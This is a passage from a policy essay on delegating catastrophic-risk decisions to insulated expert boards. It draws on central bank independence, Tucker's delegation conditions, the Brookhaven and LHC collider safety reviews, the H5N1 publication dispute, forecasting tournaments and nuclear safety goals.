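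Results like these, together with Kydland and Prescott's theory, helped persuade governments to change their laws. *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004), the background paper for their Nobel prize, traces reforms in New Zealand, Sweden and the United Kingdom to this research. The St. Louis Fed's *Central Bank Independence and Inflation* classes no central bank in its sample as strongly independent in the 1980s. By 2003, 13 of its 26 advanced economies and 15 of its 70 emerging and developing ones had strongly independent central banks. Reforms after 2016 increased independence in 35 cases and reduced it in 7, according to a survey by the economists Sylvester Eijffinger and Jakob de Haan, announced by IMFS (2026), a research institute in Frankfurt.

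The reforms may not be the reason inflation fell over much of the same period. Baumann, Schomaker and Rossi (2020), in *Estimating the Effect of Central Bank Independence on Inflation*, list several factors that could affect both independence and inflation. After years of high inflation, a country may free its central bank as one of many steps to stop it. Countries that borrow from the International Monetary Fund often have to accept a package of reforms that includes a more independent central bank. Federal countries with strong checks on government also tend to give their central banks more freedom. To isolate the effect of independence, researchers have looked for something that changes it without affecting inflation in any other way, but they have not found a strong candidate. The Congressional Research Service's *Central Bank Independence and Economic Performance* makes the similar criticism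 that independence may be only the immediate reason for low inflation, with some deeper cause behind it.

To address these problems, Baumann and colleagues mapped how economic and political conditions affect one another over time. They then estimated what inflation would have been if every country had kept an independent central bank for years, and if none had. Their method gives the right answer if the map is sound and either of two sets of statistical models is right. They found no strong support for the claim that long-lasting independence necessarily lowers inflation, even though one of them, Enzo Rossi, works at the Swiss National Bank, which presumably has an interest in the opposite result.

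More recent studies are more favourable. Athanasopoulos, Masciandaro and Romelli (2025), in *Long run inflation*, find that reforms have a much larger effect in the long run than in the short run. Their SUERF policy brief, *Long run inflation central bank independence matters*, attributes this to the persistence of inflation. For example, if 80 percent of one year's inflation carried over into the next, a reform that took 0.2 percentage points off inflation every year would eventually lower it by one point. A study of only the first year or two would miss most of the effect.

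*Do central bank reforms lead to more monetary discipline* (Jung, Romelli and Farvaque) uses data on 155 countries from 1972 to 2023 and also finds that reforms make monetary policy more disciplined and more credible. The improvement may be small. Cyprus Mail's *ECB warns central bank independence key to price stability* (2026) describes research, published on the European Central Bank's blog, that measured credibility by how close inflation came to the official target. A reform of average size raised credibility by 6 percent after ten years. The European Central Bank also has an obvious interest in the conclusion.

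Researchers disagree about where central bank independence lowers inflation. Baumann and colleagues cite three earlier studies that found an effect only in developed countries, whereas a later version of *Long Run Inflation* finds larger effects in developing ones. Independence probably lowers inflation, but nobody has a reliable figure for how much. A government also has to want low inflation before it will make its central bank independent and leave it alone. Similarly, a catastrophe board may work best in countries whose politicians already take the danger seriously, even though those countries need it least.

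### Tucker's tests

A law can take a decision away from politicians, but the board members still have to keep the promise. When the time comes, they face the same choice between wasting 100 units and risking 50. Paul Tucker, who spent three decades at the Bank of England, offers a reason they might choose differently. In The Regulatory Review's *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy*, he argues that unelected officials don't compete for short-term popularity but do care about their standing with colleagues and the public. If everyone knows what the officials are supposed to achieve, wanting a good reputation gives them a reason to achieve it.

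Tucker also rejects the most common argument for insulated boards. The case for them "cannot be expertise", he writes, because experts could publish advice and leave politicians to decide. The case is instead that politicians cannot easily bind themselves. By this reasoning, Posner's worry about the Brookhaven collider was a reason to have neutral physicists write the safety report, but did not by itself justify giving them a veto. A veto makes sense only if politicians would be likely to let the experiment go ahead despite a frightening report.

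The American Interest's review of Tucker's book *Unelected Power* (2018) lists five conditions for delegating a decision to an insulated agency. Keeping inflation low meets these conditions better than managing catastrophic risk does.

| Tucker's condition | Low inflation | A veto over dangerous projects |
|---|---|---|
| The goal is clear and outsiders can monitor it | Most central banks have a published target, and price figures come out every month | A numerical limit on risk would be clear, but nobody can observe the risk directly |
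| Parties support the goal consistently over time | No major party campaigns for high inflation | Nobody wants a pandemic, but parties differ over how much research or growth to give up to avoid one |
| There is, or could be, a commitment problem | Surprise inflation is tempting | Closing a finished project is costly, though refusing an early plan may not be |
| Accepted tools exist, and people confidently expect them to work | Interest rates usually work, with a delay | A ban stops the project, unless the developer moves it abroad |
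| The work does not generally require big choices about who gains or who holds power | Higher rates hurt borrowers, but the effect mostly passes | Closing one laboratory changes little; holding back a major technology could shift wealth and military power |

The reviewer thinks that few real agencies meet all five conditions, and Tucker concedes that governments almost never specify goals clearly enough. One example is the Federal Housing Finance Agency, which Congress created in 2008 to oversee two huge mortgage companies. It has to extend home ownership, limit risk and protect financial stability, but these aims conflict. Congress did not want to argue over which mattered most, so it left the choice to a single official whom the president could not freely dismiss.

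Tucker uses the fifth condition to keep his theory from justifying too much delegation. Commitment problems occur in every part of government, so if they were enough to justify insulation, almost everything could go to independent agencies. The economist Alan Blinder once suggested something close to that. Tucker replies that the public does not want such agencies to make big choices about basic values or about who gets what. He cites environmental policy as a field where there is too little agreement to delegate. A board on pathogen research could probably avoid this objection if it handled only a few laboratories a year. A board that could stop the release of any advanced AI system would have more trouble avoiding it, because every major company and several governments would have a stake in its decisions.

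### A board with no monthly figures

The comparison with central banks is weakest on Tucker's first condition. When inflation is 6 percent and the target is 2, everyone can see that the central bank has missed its target, but a catastrophe board could do its job badly for decades without anyone noticing.

In the laboratory example, a good record would be only weak evidence that the board works. Suppose a country approves ten such laboratories a year for fifty years, and the chances of an escape are those given above. The chance of no escape in that time is about 95 percent if the board makes sure that all 500 laboratories have the precautions, and still about 61 percent if the board is useless and none of them do. After fifty years without an escape, the public could not tell with any confidence which kind of board it had. Since nobody could see the board succeed, its members could not expect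 much credit for closing a laboratory, whereas the laboratory's owners would be sure to complain. The concern for reputation that Tucker relies on could therefore push the members towards leniency.

Developers can believe the threat without knowing the true chance of an escape, as long as they see the board close laboratories that lack the precautions. If the board publishes its inspections and decisions, anyone can check whether it is keeping its promise. Outsiders would still find it much harder to judge whether the precautions were the right ones and whether 1 in 10,000 was a sensible estimate.

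### The Financial Policy Committee

Boards that guard against financial crises are a closer comparison, because such crises are rarer than changes in inflation, though more common than global catastrophes. The British Parliament created one, the Financial Policy Committee of the Bank of England, in a 2012 law after the banking crisis of 2008. The committee looks for dangers to the financial system as a whole. It can instruct bank regulators to tighten certain rules, such as how much capital banks must hold against losses, and make recommendations on other matters.

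Money and Banking's *Time Consistency* gives bank regulation as another example of Kydland and Prescott's problem. A government may announce that it will never rescue a failing bank, but if a large bank is about to collapse and take others with it, a rescue is usually cheaper than letting it fail. Bankers know this and take bigger risks, much as people build on the flood plain. The committee tries to reduce the number of banks that will need a rescue, rather than threatening to let them fail. It makes them hold more capital in good years, when this costs relatively little. A catastrophe board could copy this timing by concentrating on designs and early tests, before a project becomes too expensive to stop.

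The committee also has a partial substitute for the monthly inflation figures. Since 2014 the Bank of England has regularly run stress tests, which estimate how much capital each major bank would have left after an imaginary slump, such as a deep recession with a collapse in house prices. The Bank publishes the results, so outsiders can judge how well prepared the banks are without waiting for a crisis. A board for pathogen research could publish the results of surprise inspections and containment drills.

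The committee has been flexible as well as cautious. In March 2020, at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, it cut one of its capital requirements, a buffer that it raises in good times, from 1 percent to zero so that banks could keep lending. Rogoff's ideal official responds to shocks in this way. But the committee has never had to make a decision like closing a finished laboratory. Its measures typically make loans slightly more expensive or harder to get. In 2014, for instance, it recommended that lenders limit loans that are large relative to the borrower's income to 15 percent of their new mortgages. This made it harder for some buyers to get a house but didn't put any bank out of business.

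Insulated experts have also been too lenient about financial risk. Before 2008, central bankers and regulators meeting in Basel, Switzerland, set international standards for bank capital. The American Interest's reviewer points out that the 2004 version let banks calculate their own requirements from internal models, which encouraged them to underestimate their risks. The regulators were well shielded from voters and had a goal that nearly everyone shared, but many of them came from the institutions they regulated.

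Stress tests can also miss the part of the financial system where a crisis starts. Some pension funds had invested with borrowed money, and when British government bond prices fell suddenly in September 2022, these funds had to sell bonds quickly. Their sales pushed prices down further, and the Bank of England had to buy bonds. The committee had looked at the funds' borrowing in 2018, but the annual tests covered banks. Banking regulators can at least base their scenarios on centuries of crises. A board responsible for a kind of disaster that has never happened would have to invent its scenarios and estimate their likelihood without such a record.

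## How experts judge a disaster that has never happened

Physicists have had to work without such a record since the 1940s. Before the first atomic bomb test, scientists at Los Alamos studied whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere. They found convincing physical reasons why it could not, but gave no probability. Arthur Compton, a leader of the bomb project, reportedly said later that he would have stopped the test if the chance of global catastrophe had been above three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. Kent (2003) reports in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* that Hans Bethe, a key figure in the original work, thought Compton had made the number up. A board that has to apply a numerical limit on risk will also be tempted to make up a number.

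### Brookhaven and the Moon

In 1999, readers wrote to *Scientific American* fearing that the Brookhaven collider might create a black hole. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied in the magazine that it could not. He added that it might create strangelets, though he thought a disaster "not plausible". Reporters began asking about strangelets, and the laboratory's director asked four physicists for a safety review. Wilczek, whom *The Black Hole Case* (2009) calls the "inadvertent rabble-rouser", was one of them. Johnson (2016) reports in *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* that another member, Robert Jaffe, called the safety question "absurd" in an interview several weeks before the panel finished its work.

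Jaffe, Busza and colleagues argued mainly from theory in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*. A strangelet, a small lump of strange matter, could destroy the Earth only if strange matter is stable in bulk, if strangelets also last, if a collision can make one, and if it has a negative charge, so that it attracts atomic nuclei instead of repelling them. The panel considered each of these conditions unlikely.

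The panel also looked for places where nature had already run the experiment. Cosmic rays are fast particles from space, and some of them are heavy nuclei like those in the collider. Physicists had wondered, for example, whether a violent collision could tip empty space into a different state, which would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything. About 10⁴⁷ comparable cosmic-ray collisions have taken place close enough for their effects to have reached us, and the collider would add about 2 × 10¹¹ in ten years. The panel therefore put an upper limit on the risk:

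planned collisions ÷ collisions already survived = 2 × 10¹¹ ÷ 10⁴⁷ = 2 × 10⁻³⁶

The evidence on strangelets is much weaker. Cosmic rays have hit the Moon, which has no atmosphere to shield it, for billions of years without turning it into strange matter. But the collider would smash gold nuclei together, and gold is so rare in cosmic rays that the panel had to count collisions between iron nuclei, which are less than a third as heavy. On one set of cautious assumptions, the Moon's survival showed only that the chance of disaster was below about 1 in 10,000 over the collider's life. The first version of the review said that this left "a comfortable margin of error".

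With six billion people alive, a 1-in-10,000 chance of killing everyone amounts to 600,000 expected deaths. After Kent objected, the panel lowered its limit on the risk by a factor of ten, dropped the reassuring phrase and said it had not tried to decide how much risk was acceptable. By Kent's arithmetic, the new limit still allowed 60,000 expected deaths. The true risk could be far lower than the limit, or zero, and the panel thought its theoretical arguments were enough without the evidence from the Moon. In April 2003, Brookhaven's website still directed readers to the original version, and Kent knew of no attempt to get the collider reauthorised on the basis of the revised one.

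The limits are also less strict than they look. They correspond to a danger at which cosmic rays would have made, on average, one deadly strangelet on the Moon in its whole history. The Moon would then have had a 37 percent chance (e⁻¹) of escaping, so its survival is hardly surprising. Scientists usually ask for 95 percent confidence, which would require an average of about three and make each limit about three times as high.

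A separate team at CERN, which was planning a similar experiment, based its estimate on the number of supernovae. If cosmic rays made dangerous strangelets in space, some would drift into stars and make them explode, and astronomers would see more supernovae than they do. From this the team derived an upper limit on the risk of 1 in 500 million a year, the figure Parson later used against Posner. The team concluded that it was safe to run the collider for 500 million years. Johnson compares this to saying that it is safe to live for a century on land that floods once a century.

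Each team found a flaw in the other's argument. The CERN team described a kind of strangelet that forms only when gold hits gold, so the Moon's survival would not rule it out. In its revised review, the Brookhaven team accepted that some strangelets might decay in space before reaching a star and yet last long enough in a laboratory to destroy the Earth. Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, listed further loopholes, though he noted that none affected the theoretical case. The two teams were both trying to show that the collider was safe, and a team assigned to find fault would probably have found the flaws in their arguments sooner.

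### The Large Hadron Collider

In 2008, CERN was about to start the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which was more powerful than earlier colliders, and asked five physicists to update a 2003 safety report. Four worked in CERN's own theory division and one at an institute in Moscow.

Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) calculated in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* that cosmic rays with at least the energy of an LHC collision have struck the Earth more than 3 × 10²² times. Each of the two main detectors would record about 10¹⁷ collisions, so cosmic rays had already produced the equivalent of the whole programme about 100,000 times on Earth alone.

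The comparison has one serious weakness. Anything a cosmic ray creates when it hits the Earth flies onwards at great speed and may pass straight through, but the LHC's two beams meet head-on, so a new particle could be slow enough to stay. The group therefore added further arguments about black holes. Tiny black holes should evaporate almost at once by giving off Hawking radiation, although no experiment had detected this radiation directly. If they did not evaporate, electrically charged ones made by cosmic rays would already have collected inside the Earth and the Sun, with no visible effect. Neutral ones could have escaped from the Earth, but white dwarfs and neutron stars are dense enough to have stopped them. The black holes would then have destroyed those stars, yet astronomers can see some that are very old.

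The group concluded that there was no basis for concern. Its case against strangelets assumed that a heavy-ion collision behaves like a furnace, far too hot for a strangelet to form. The group said the first thousand such collisions would test this assumption.

CERN's case was stronger than Brookhaven's because the argument from dense stars still works if the theory of Hawking radiation is wrong and black holes don't evaporate. But CERN had again chosen the reviewers, mostly from its own staff, and had built nearly all of the machine before they reported.

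### Johnson on agencies that judge themselves

US law let Brookhaven decide for itself whether its collider was safe enough. Johnson contrasts this with how the Environmental Protection Agency and the Food and Drug Administration treat everyone else, often acting when a product gives one person a one-in-a-million chance of dying.

Johnson argues that an agency will tend to underestimate the danger of its own experiments, even if its scientists are honest, because it gets most of the benefit while everyone shares the risk. His example is Mike Mullane, a space shuttle astronaut who was assigned the seat by the escape hatch and was supposed to open it for the crew in an emergency. Mullane stayed on the upper deck during re-entry to see the view. He thought the view was worth risking his own life, but the rest of the crew had not made that choice.

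Career concerns can also discourage experts from raising a risk. Samuel Goudsmit, who ran Brookhaven's physics department in the 1950s, wrote that he would keep physicists off the laboratory's accelerator if their temperament might harm the cooperative spirit, however good they were. A physicist there could reasonably expect trouble for suggesting that the accelerator might destroy the world. Johnson also cites research showing that experts are more overconfident than lay people.

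His other main example is Cassini, a NASA spacecraft that carried plutonium and swung past Earth in August 1999 on its way to Saturn. NASA put the chance of an accident during the swing-by at less than 1 in a million, and the chance that a software error would send the craft off course at 3 in a trillion. Weeks after Cassini passed safely, NASA lost another spacecraft, the Mars Climate Orbiter, because part of its software used imperial units instead of metric ones.

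Johnson proposes letting people challenge such experiments in court, where they can currently do little. The law that allows people to sue the federal government for injuries provides compensation only after the harm, and it exempts decisions that involve policy judgement. When opponents tried to stop Cassini under environmental law, the judge could check only whether NASA had considered the dangers, not whether it had judged them correctly. Johnson wants Congress to allow lawsuits over catastrophic and irreversible risks, or judges to allow them by reinterpreting existing law. The court would then decide, without deferring to the agency, whether the risk was acceptable.

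A judge would not need to understand strangelets to ask who chose the reviewers, how quickly they worked, how new the theory was and how many assumptions the argument needed. Lawyers could obtain internal documents and question the scientists. Johnson cites a 1946 case in which an appeals court stopped a coal company from removing the pillars that held up its mine under a railway, although the court accepted that the odds were probably against a disaster.

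These questions can show that a safety review is unreliable, but they don't show how dangerous the experiment is. A judge who distrusts the review still has to allow the experiment, forbid it or ask for better evidence. Lawsuits also tend to come after the agency has spent the money. A standing board could ask Johnson's questions at the design stage and order a second review itself. Johnson chose his cases because they look bad, and he has no figures on how often agencies judge such risks well.

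### The chance that the argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why NASA's 3 in a trillion should worry a reader more than it reassures. A safety report gives the chance of disaster if its argument is sound. Someone deciding whether to go ahead needs the chance of disaster, and the argument may contain a mistake. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, then

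P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The total risk is the risk if the argument is sound times the chance that it is sound, plus the risk if the argument is flawed times the chance that it is flawed.

Suppose a report puts the risk of disaster at 1 in a billion. A reader thinks there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that the report's argument is flawed and, if it is, a 1-in-1,000 chance of disaster. The case in which the argument is sound contributes just under 1 in a billion to the reader's estimate, and the case in which it is flawed contributes 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or 1 in a million. The total is about 1 in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and 99.9 percent of it comes from the possible flaw.

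A smaller figure in the report would hardly change this. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, one of the five LHC reviewers, spoke at a conference in Oxford of a black-hole risk below 10⁻⁴⁰. Even with that figure, the total risk would still be 1 in a million if the doubts about the argument stayed the same.

The chance of a flaw may be higher than 1 in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all papers received the scrutiny that those in leading journals get, and many flawed papers never need retracting. Hospital staff get 1 to 2 percent of drug doses wrong, even though lives depend on them. Ord and colleagues suggest assessing the theory, the model built from it and the calculations separately, since the argument fails if any one of them does. For example,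 if the theory is 99.9 percent reliable, the model 99 percent and the calculations 99.9 percent, the chance of a flaw is 1.2 percent. NASA lost its Mars orbiter because of a calculation error. Wilczek's assurance about black holes relied on theoretical assumptions that later work on string theory undermined.

Ord and colleagues argue that a flaw is more likely to mean that the report understates the risk than that it overstates it, because a figure of 1 in a billion can rise a great deal but can hardly fall. Any argument can be wrong, so they suggest supporting an experiment's safety with several arguments that don't depend on one another. It is much less likely that all of them are wrong, so an experiment could still pass.

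| Chance that the argument is flawed | Risk if it is flawed | Total risk, when the report says 1 in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in a million |
| 1 in a million (two independent arguments, each with a 1-in-1,000 chance of a flaw) | 1 in 1,000 | About 2 in a billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a billion | About 1 in a billion |

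The last row shows the formula's main weakness, which is that the result depends on how dangerous the experiment would be if the argument failed, and nobody has a good way to estimate that. A mistake in the Moon argument would not make strangelets likely, since the theoretical objections to them would remain. The total can be alarming or comfortable depending on whether someone chooses 1 in 1,000, as a critic might, or 1 in a billion, as a defender might. Both have to state their estimate to use the formula, although it doesn't settle who is right.

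The chance of error also matters less when the estimated risk is already high. If the estimate is 10 percent, allowing for a small chance of error might raise it to 10.001 percent. Making this allowance is therefore most useful for dangers like the collider's, where the whole case for going ahead is that the probability is tiny.

### A biosecurity board that reversed itself

All the collider reviewers were physicists. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government on research that could be misused, has drawn members from more fields, including microbiology, public health, law and security. In 2011 it examined two unpublished studies of H5N1 bird flu, a virus that had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it. Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin had each altered the virus so that it spread through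 the air between ferrets, which researchers use as a stand-in for people.

In December 2011 the board unanimously recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the details needed to repeat the work. In March 2012, after reviewing revised versions of both papers, it voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's in full and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's.

The majority supported publication because the revised papers had persuaded them that the results would not immediately help someone cause harm, and that knowing the mutations could help health officials spot dangerous strains in birds. They also noted Fouchier's clarification that the ferrets that caught his virus through the air had not died. The government had found no workable way to give the details only to scientists who needed them, so the choice was between publishing everything and suppressing most of it.

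Michael Osterholm, an epidemiologist in the minority, complained to the National Institutes of Health that officials had arranged the meeting's agenda and speakers to produce this result. He also objected that the board had relied on virologists who did similar research. This was close to Posner's complaint about Brookhaven. The NSABB itself had a mixed membership, but choosing who speaks to a board can influence it almost as much as choosing its members.

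The papers had changed between the two decisions, so the reversal does not prove that either was wrong, and a board that never changed its mind would be worse than one that sometimes did. But the members were still judging how likely someone was to misuse a method that nobody had misused before, and a third of them disagreed with the rest about the same paper.

The NSABB could only advise, so the government was free to bypass it. In May 2025 Donald Trump suspended federal funding for dangerous experiments that make pathogens more harmful or more transmissible, and ordered a new oversight policy within 120 days. He told the White House science office, rather than the board, to write it with the national security adviser and the agencies.

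### What forecasting contests have found

If experts disagree, a board might give more weight to those with the best record of prediction. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute tested the limits of this approach in a tournament with 80 experts on catastrophic risks and related subjects and 89 "superforecasters", people who had done unusually well at predicting short-term events. The two groups gave very different answers.

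| Event by 2100 | Experts' median | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| A catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years | 20% | 9% |

The participants spent months exchanging arguments in teams, and the institute offered money for good forecasts and persuasive reasons. The organisers could not score predictions about 2100 in time to pay for them, so on some questions they rewarded people for predicting what other participants would say. The two groups still disagreed widely at the end.

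In 2025 the institute checked the predictions that had come due. The experts and the superforecasters had been about equally accurate overall, and both had underestimated AI progress. That July, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. The experts had put the chance of this happening by 2025 at 8.6 percent, and the superforecasters at 2.3 percent. In 2026 the institute reported that recent test results suggested the median expert was substantially underestimating AI progress.

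These misses don't show that the higher estimates of extinction are right, because someone can misjudge how quickly AI learns mathematics and still be right about whether it will kill everyone. In the 2025 check, people who had forecast well were not clearly more or less worried about extinction than people who had forecast badly. A board could use such records to choose members who are good at judging the next few years, but not to decide whose estimate of extinction to believe.

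*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues against dismissing such numbers as too poor to use, because risk managers often have to work with vague and disputed probabilities that come from experts' judgement, and waiting for better ones is itself a decision with risks. This is right when somebody has to decide, but it doesn't settle what a board should do when its experts' estimates differ by a factor of eight, as they did on AI.

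### How much evidence is enough

Part of the disagreement may be about what to do with uncertain evidence. Philosophers call this the problem of inductive risk, the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. In 1953 Richard Rudner argued that scientists cannot avoid value judgements, because how much evidence they should demand depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, people testing belt buckles can tolerate more doubt than people testing a drug for poison.

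A board's decision can be written in the same way. Let p be the chance that an experiment is dangerous, L the loss from allowing a dangerous one, and B the benefit lost by forbidding a safe one. Allowing the experiment is the better choice only if pL is smaller than (1 − p)B, which means that

p < B / (B + L)

If the loss is 999 times the benefit, the board should allow the experiment only when the probability of disaster is below 1 in 1,000. Two members who agree completely about the physics can therefore vote differently if they value the benefit and the loss differently.

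The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses. They can report a probability and let someone else decide what to do. The revised Brookhaven review followed this advice when it declined to say how much risk was acceptable. But as the philosopher Heather Douglas later argued, scientists also make value judgements before they have a probability to report. The Brookhaven panel, for example, had to decide whether iron was similar enough to gold. If wrongly deciding that it was could lead to the Earth's destruction, the panel should have demanded more evidence of similarity than it would for an ordinary paper.

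Kent's attempt to set a limit shows how much can depend on values alone. He compared the collider with established policy on radiation hazards and concluded that the chance of catastrophe should be no higher than about 10⁻¹⁵ a year, even if future generations count for nothing. He then counted future generations as well. Ten billion people living at any one time for a billion years, with each life lasting a hundred years, makes 10¹⁷ lives, or ten million times the number alive at once. This lowers the limit by the same factor, to 10⁻²² a year, without any change in the facts about strangelets. Kent acknowledged that a full analysis would also have to count the benefits of the research, which might include a small chance of a discovery that saves many lives.

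### Cremer and Kemp on existential-risk research

If values affect the answer this much, it matters who does the research. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) accuse the field that studies human extinction of building a small group's values into its methods. They call the field's most influential outlook the "techno-utopian approach", which holds that an advanced future could contain vast numbers of happy beings, possibly no longer human, and that we have an overwhelming duty to bring that future about.

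This techno-utopian outlook affects what counts as a risk. According to a definition by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, humanity suffers an existential catastrophe if it never reaches technological maturity. Cremer and Kemp point out that a billion years of fair and sustainable life without major technological progress would then fall into the same category as extinction in a nuclear war, and they think few people would agree. In one survey they cite, only 23.6 percent of philosophers accepted consequentialism, the wider family of moral theories that includes this outlook. They also note that a few very rich donors have paid for much of the research.

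Cremer and Kemp want researchers to separate the study of how humanity might die out from the question of whether extinction would be worse than other disasters. They also call for more varied researchers and methods, and for democratic deliberation about what to do.

Cremer and Kemp's evidence about membership is weaker than their evidence about definitions. Their figures on who holds transhumanist views come from a 2007 survey of a transhumanist association, not of extinction researchers, and 90 percent of the respondents were men. They also accept that an unrepresentative view may be correct. A random sample of the public would represent people's values better, but probably nobody in it could check a calculation about neutron stars.

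Another reply is that concern about extinction does not depend on the techno-utopian outlook. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2023), Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which counts only people alive today, justifies spending much more on prevention. Kent's figure of 60,000 expected deaths at Brookhaven also leaves out future generations. This reply supports the study of extinction risk more than it supports the field's methods. A board that adopted Bostrom's definition would still have to treat a halt to technological progress as a catastrophe, and might approve a dangerous project to avoid such a halt.

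### Membership, second reviews and dissent

Several of the worst mistakes at Brookhaven and CERN were about risk rather than physics. The reviewers confused a yearly limit with a guarantee of safety, and called a 1-in-10,000 limit comfortable. A statistician or a specialist in risk would probably have caught both, so a technical board on colliders should include such people, along with physicists from neighbouring fields who understand the theory but will not use the machine. Kent similarly asked for experts with no stake in the experiment, and for society to agree on limits on risk before anyone proposes an experiment.

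Members from other fields can't check everything, so the board also needs a second review by an outside team. If that team repeats the first team's calculation with the same model, it will catch arithmetic errors but repeat any mistake in the theory. It should look for a different argument, as the LHC group did with dense stars, and be paid for finding faults in the original one. The board should commission this review before construction, while a bad result can still change the design.

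An approval should also end when the facts behind it change. Brookhaven planned to collide gold nuclei for ten years. It has since upgraded the machine, run it for longer than planned, and used copper and uranium as well. Johnson found in 2016 that Brookhaven had done no new safety assessment. A board could require a new review for every such change, and whenever reviewers withdraw or correct a figure the board relied on.

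The board should record disagreement. Each member could write down an estimate and the reasons for it before hearing the others, which makes it harder for a confident colleague or a loyal staff to produce a false consensus. If the board publishes the estimates, opponents of a decision will quote the dissenters and may harass the majority. The board could leave out the names, as long as it publishes the reasons so that outsiders can check them.

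The board must also decide in advance how to combine the estimates. Suppose six members put a risk at 1 in a billion and a seventh puts it at 1 in 1,000. The median is 1 in a billion, but the average is about 1 in 7,000, almost entirely because of the seventh member's estimate. If the limit is 1 in a million, the experiment passes if the board uses the median and fails if it uses the average. A board that picks the method after seeing the estimates can therefore choose the verdict. Whatever the result, the board should publish the seventh member's reasons.

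## How a remit is written and how it expands

If the board chooses the limit of 1 in a million in that example, it decides how much danger the public should accept, and expertise in virology or physics gives its members no special claim to decide that. If the legislature writes the limit into the remit, the board only has to find out which projects exceed it. A complete remit settles the limit and five other matters.

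| Part of the remit | What it settles | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Which harm the board exists to prevent | The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) protects the public from the hazards of civilian nuclear power |
| Objective | How much protection is enough, in a form that outsiders can check | The British government gives the Bank of England an inflation target of 2 percent |
| Powers | What the board may order, and whom | British safety inspectors can order a factory to stop using a machine |
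| Trigger | What must be true before the board uses a power | The inspector must believe that the machine could seriously injure someone |
| Exclusions | What the board may not do, even to serve its purpose | The European Central Bank may not buy bonds directly from a government |
| Emergency conduct | Who decides when a disaster calls for something outside the remit | Under Paul Tucker's rules, only elected politicians may extend the powers |

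### Tucker's design precepts

Tucker's book sets seven conditions for delegating a decision at all. Five are those The American Interest lists. The other two are that the legislature must be able to oversee the agency and that society must be able to reward the agency's officials with esteem. The book also gives five precepts for how to delegate, which Money and Banking's *Making Unelected Power Legitimate* reprints. Under the first, legislators should state the agency's purpose, objectives, powers and the limits of its authority. Outsiders must be able to monitor the objective, and the public must broadly understand it. If there are several objectives, legislators should rank them, so that the agency pursues a lower one only as far as the higher ones allow. The agency should restrict people's freedom no more than its purpose requires, and it should not create crimes or impose ruinous fines.

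Second, a committee should make the decisions after discussion, with one vote per member. Third, the agency should publish the principles by which it will use its discretion. Fourth, it should release enough information for legislators to judge its work and, separately, whether the law behind it still makes sense. Fifth, in an emergency, an agency that wants to use a legal power in a way nobody imagined should consult elected politicians first, and only they may give it new powers.

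The rule against ruinous fines is hard to reconcile with a catastrophe board's power to close a finished laboratory. Closure isn't a fine, but it can ruin the owner just as a fine can, and the threat works only because the owner has so much to lose. A remit can reduce the conflict by letting the owner reopen once the missing precautions are in place.

Under Tucker's arrangement, politicians choose the goal and the agency chooses how to reach it. Economists call this instrument independence without goal independence. The European Central Bank (ECB) has more freedom, because the EU treaties require stable prices without saying what rate of inflation counts as stable. The bank chose a figure below 2 percent in 1998 and has since revised it twice. Brookings' *Balancing the Technocrats* calls this undemocratic, arguing that how much inflation a society will tolerate is a political question for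 parliament.

Many remits are vaguer still. *Unelected Power* (Tucker, 2018), the slides for a talk at Columbia University, lists several from the United States. The Environmental Protection Agency must protect health with an "adequate margin of safety", and the energy regulator must keep charges "just and reasonable". Vague wording also weakens an agency's insulation from politics. The Securities and Exchange Commission has to protect investors, keep markets orderly and help companies raise money, so a president who wants more emphasis on raising money can appoint a chair who shares that preference, without changing the law.

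Writing a clear goal is harder than calling for one. Tucker himself concedes in The Regulatory Review that no neat line separates politics from administration, and that what counts as political can be settled only through politics.

### The safety goals for nuclear reactors

Nuclear regulators have tried longer than most to turn a vague purpose into numbers. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 required "adequate protection" of the public and left the regulator to define it. For decades the regulator licensed reactors without stating how much risk remained. In November 1979, months after the Three Mile Island accident, the federal appeals judge David Bazelon told an audience of engineers that Congress, and ultimately the people, rather than experts, had to decide what level of radiation to accept while the medical evidence was incomplete. He argued that the experts' duty was to disclose their assumptions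 and doubts (*Risk and Democracy*, Bazelon 1980).

Congress did not take up the task, so the NRC chose its own safety goal, much as the ECB did. According to the NRC's August 2025 history, *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, the first trial goals came in 1980 from the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of experts that reviews the NRC's work. The commissioners adopted a final version in 1986.

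The 1986 policy has two numerical objectives. For an average person living within a mile of a plant, the risk of a prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1 percent of the risk of death from all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the risk of a fatal cancer from the plant should be no more than 0.1 percent of the risk from all other causes. In guidance that the NRC has endorsed for new designs, these become 1 in 2 million a year for prompt death and 1 in 500,000 a year for cancer.

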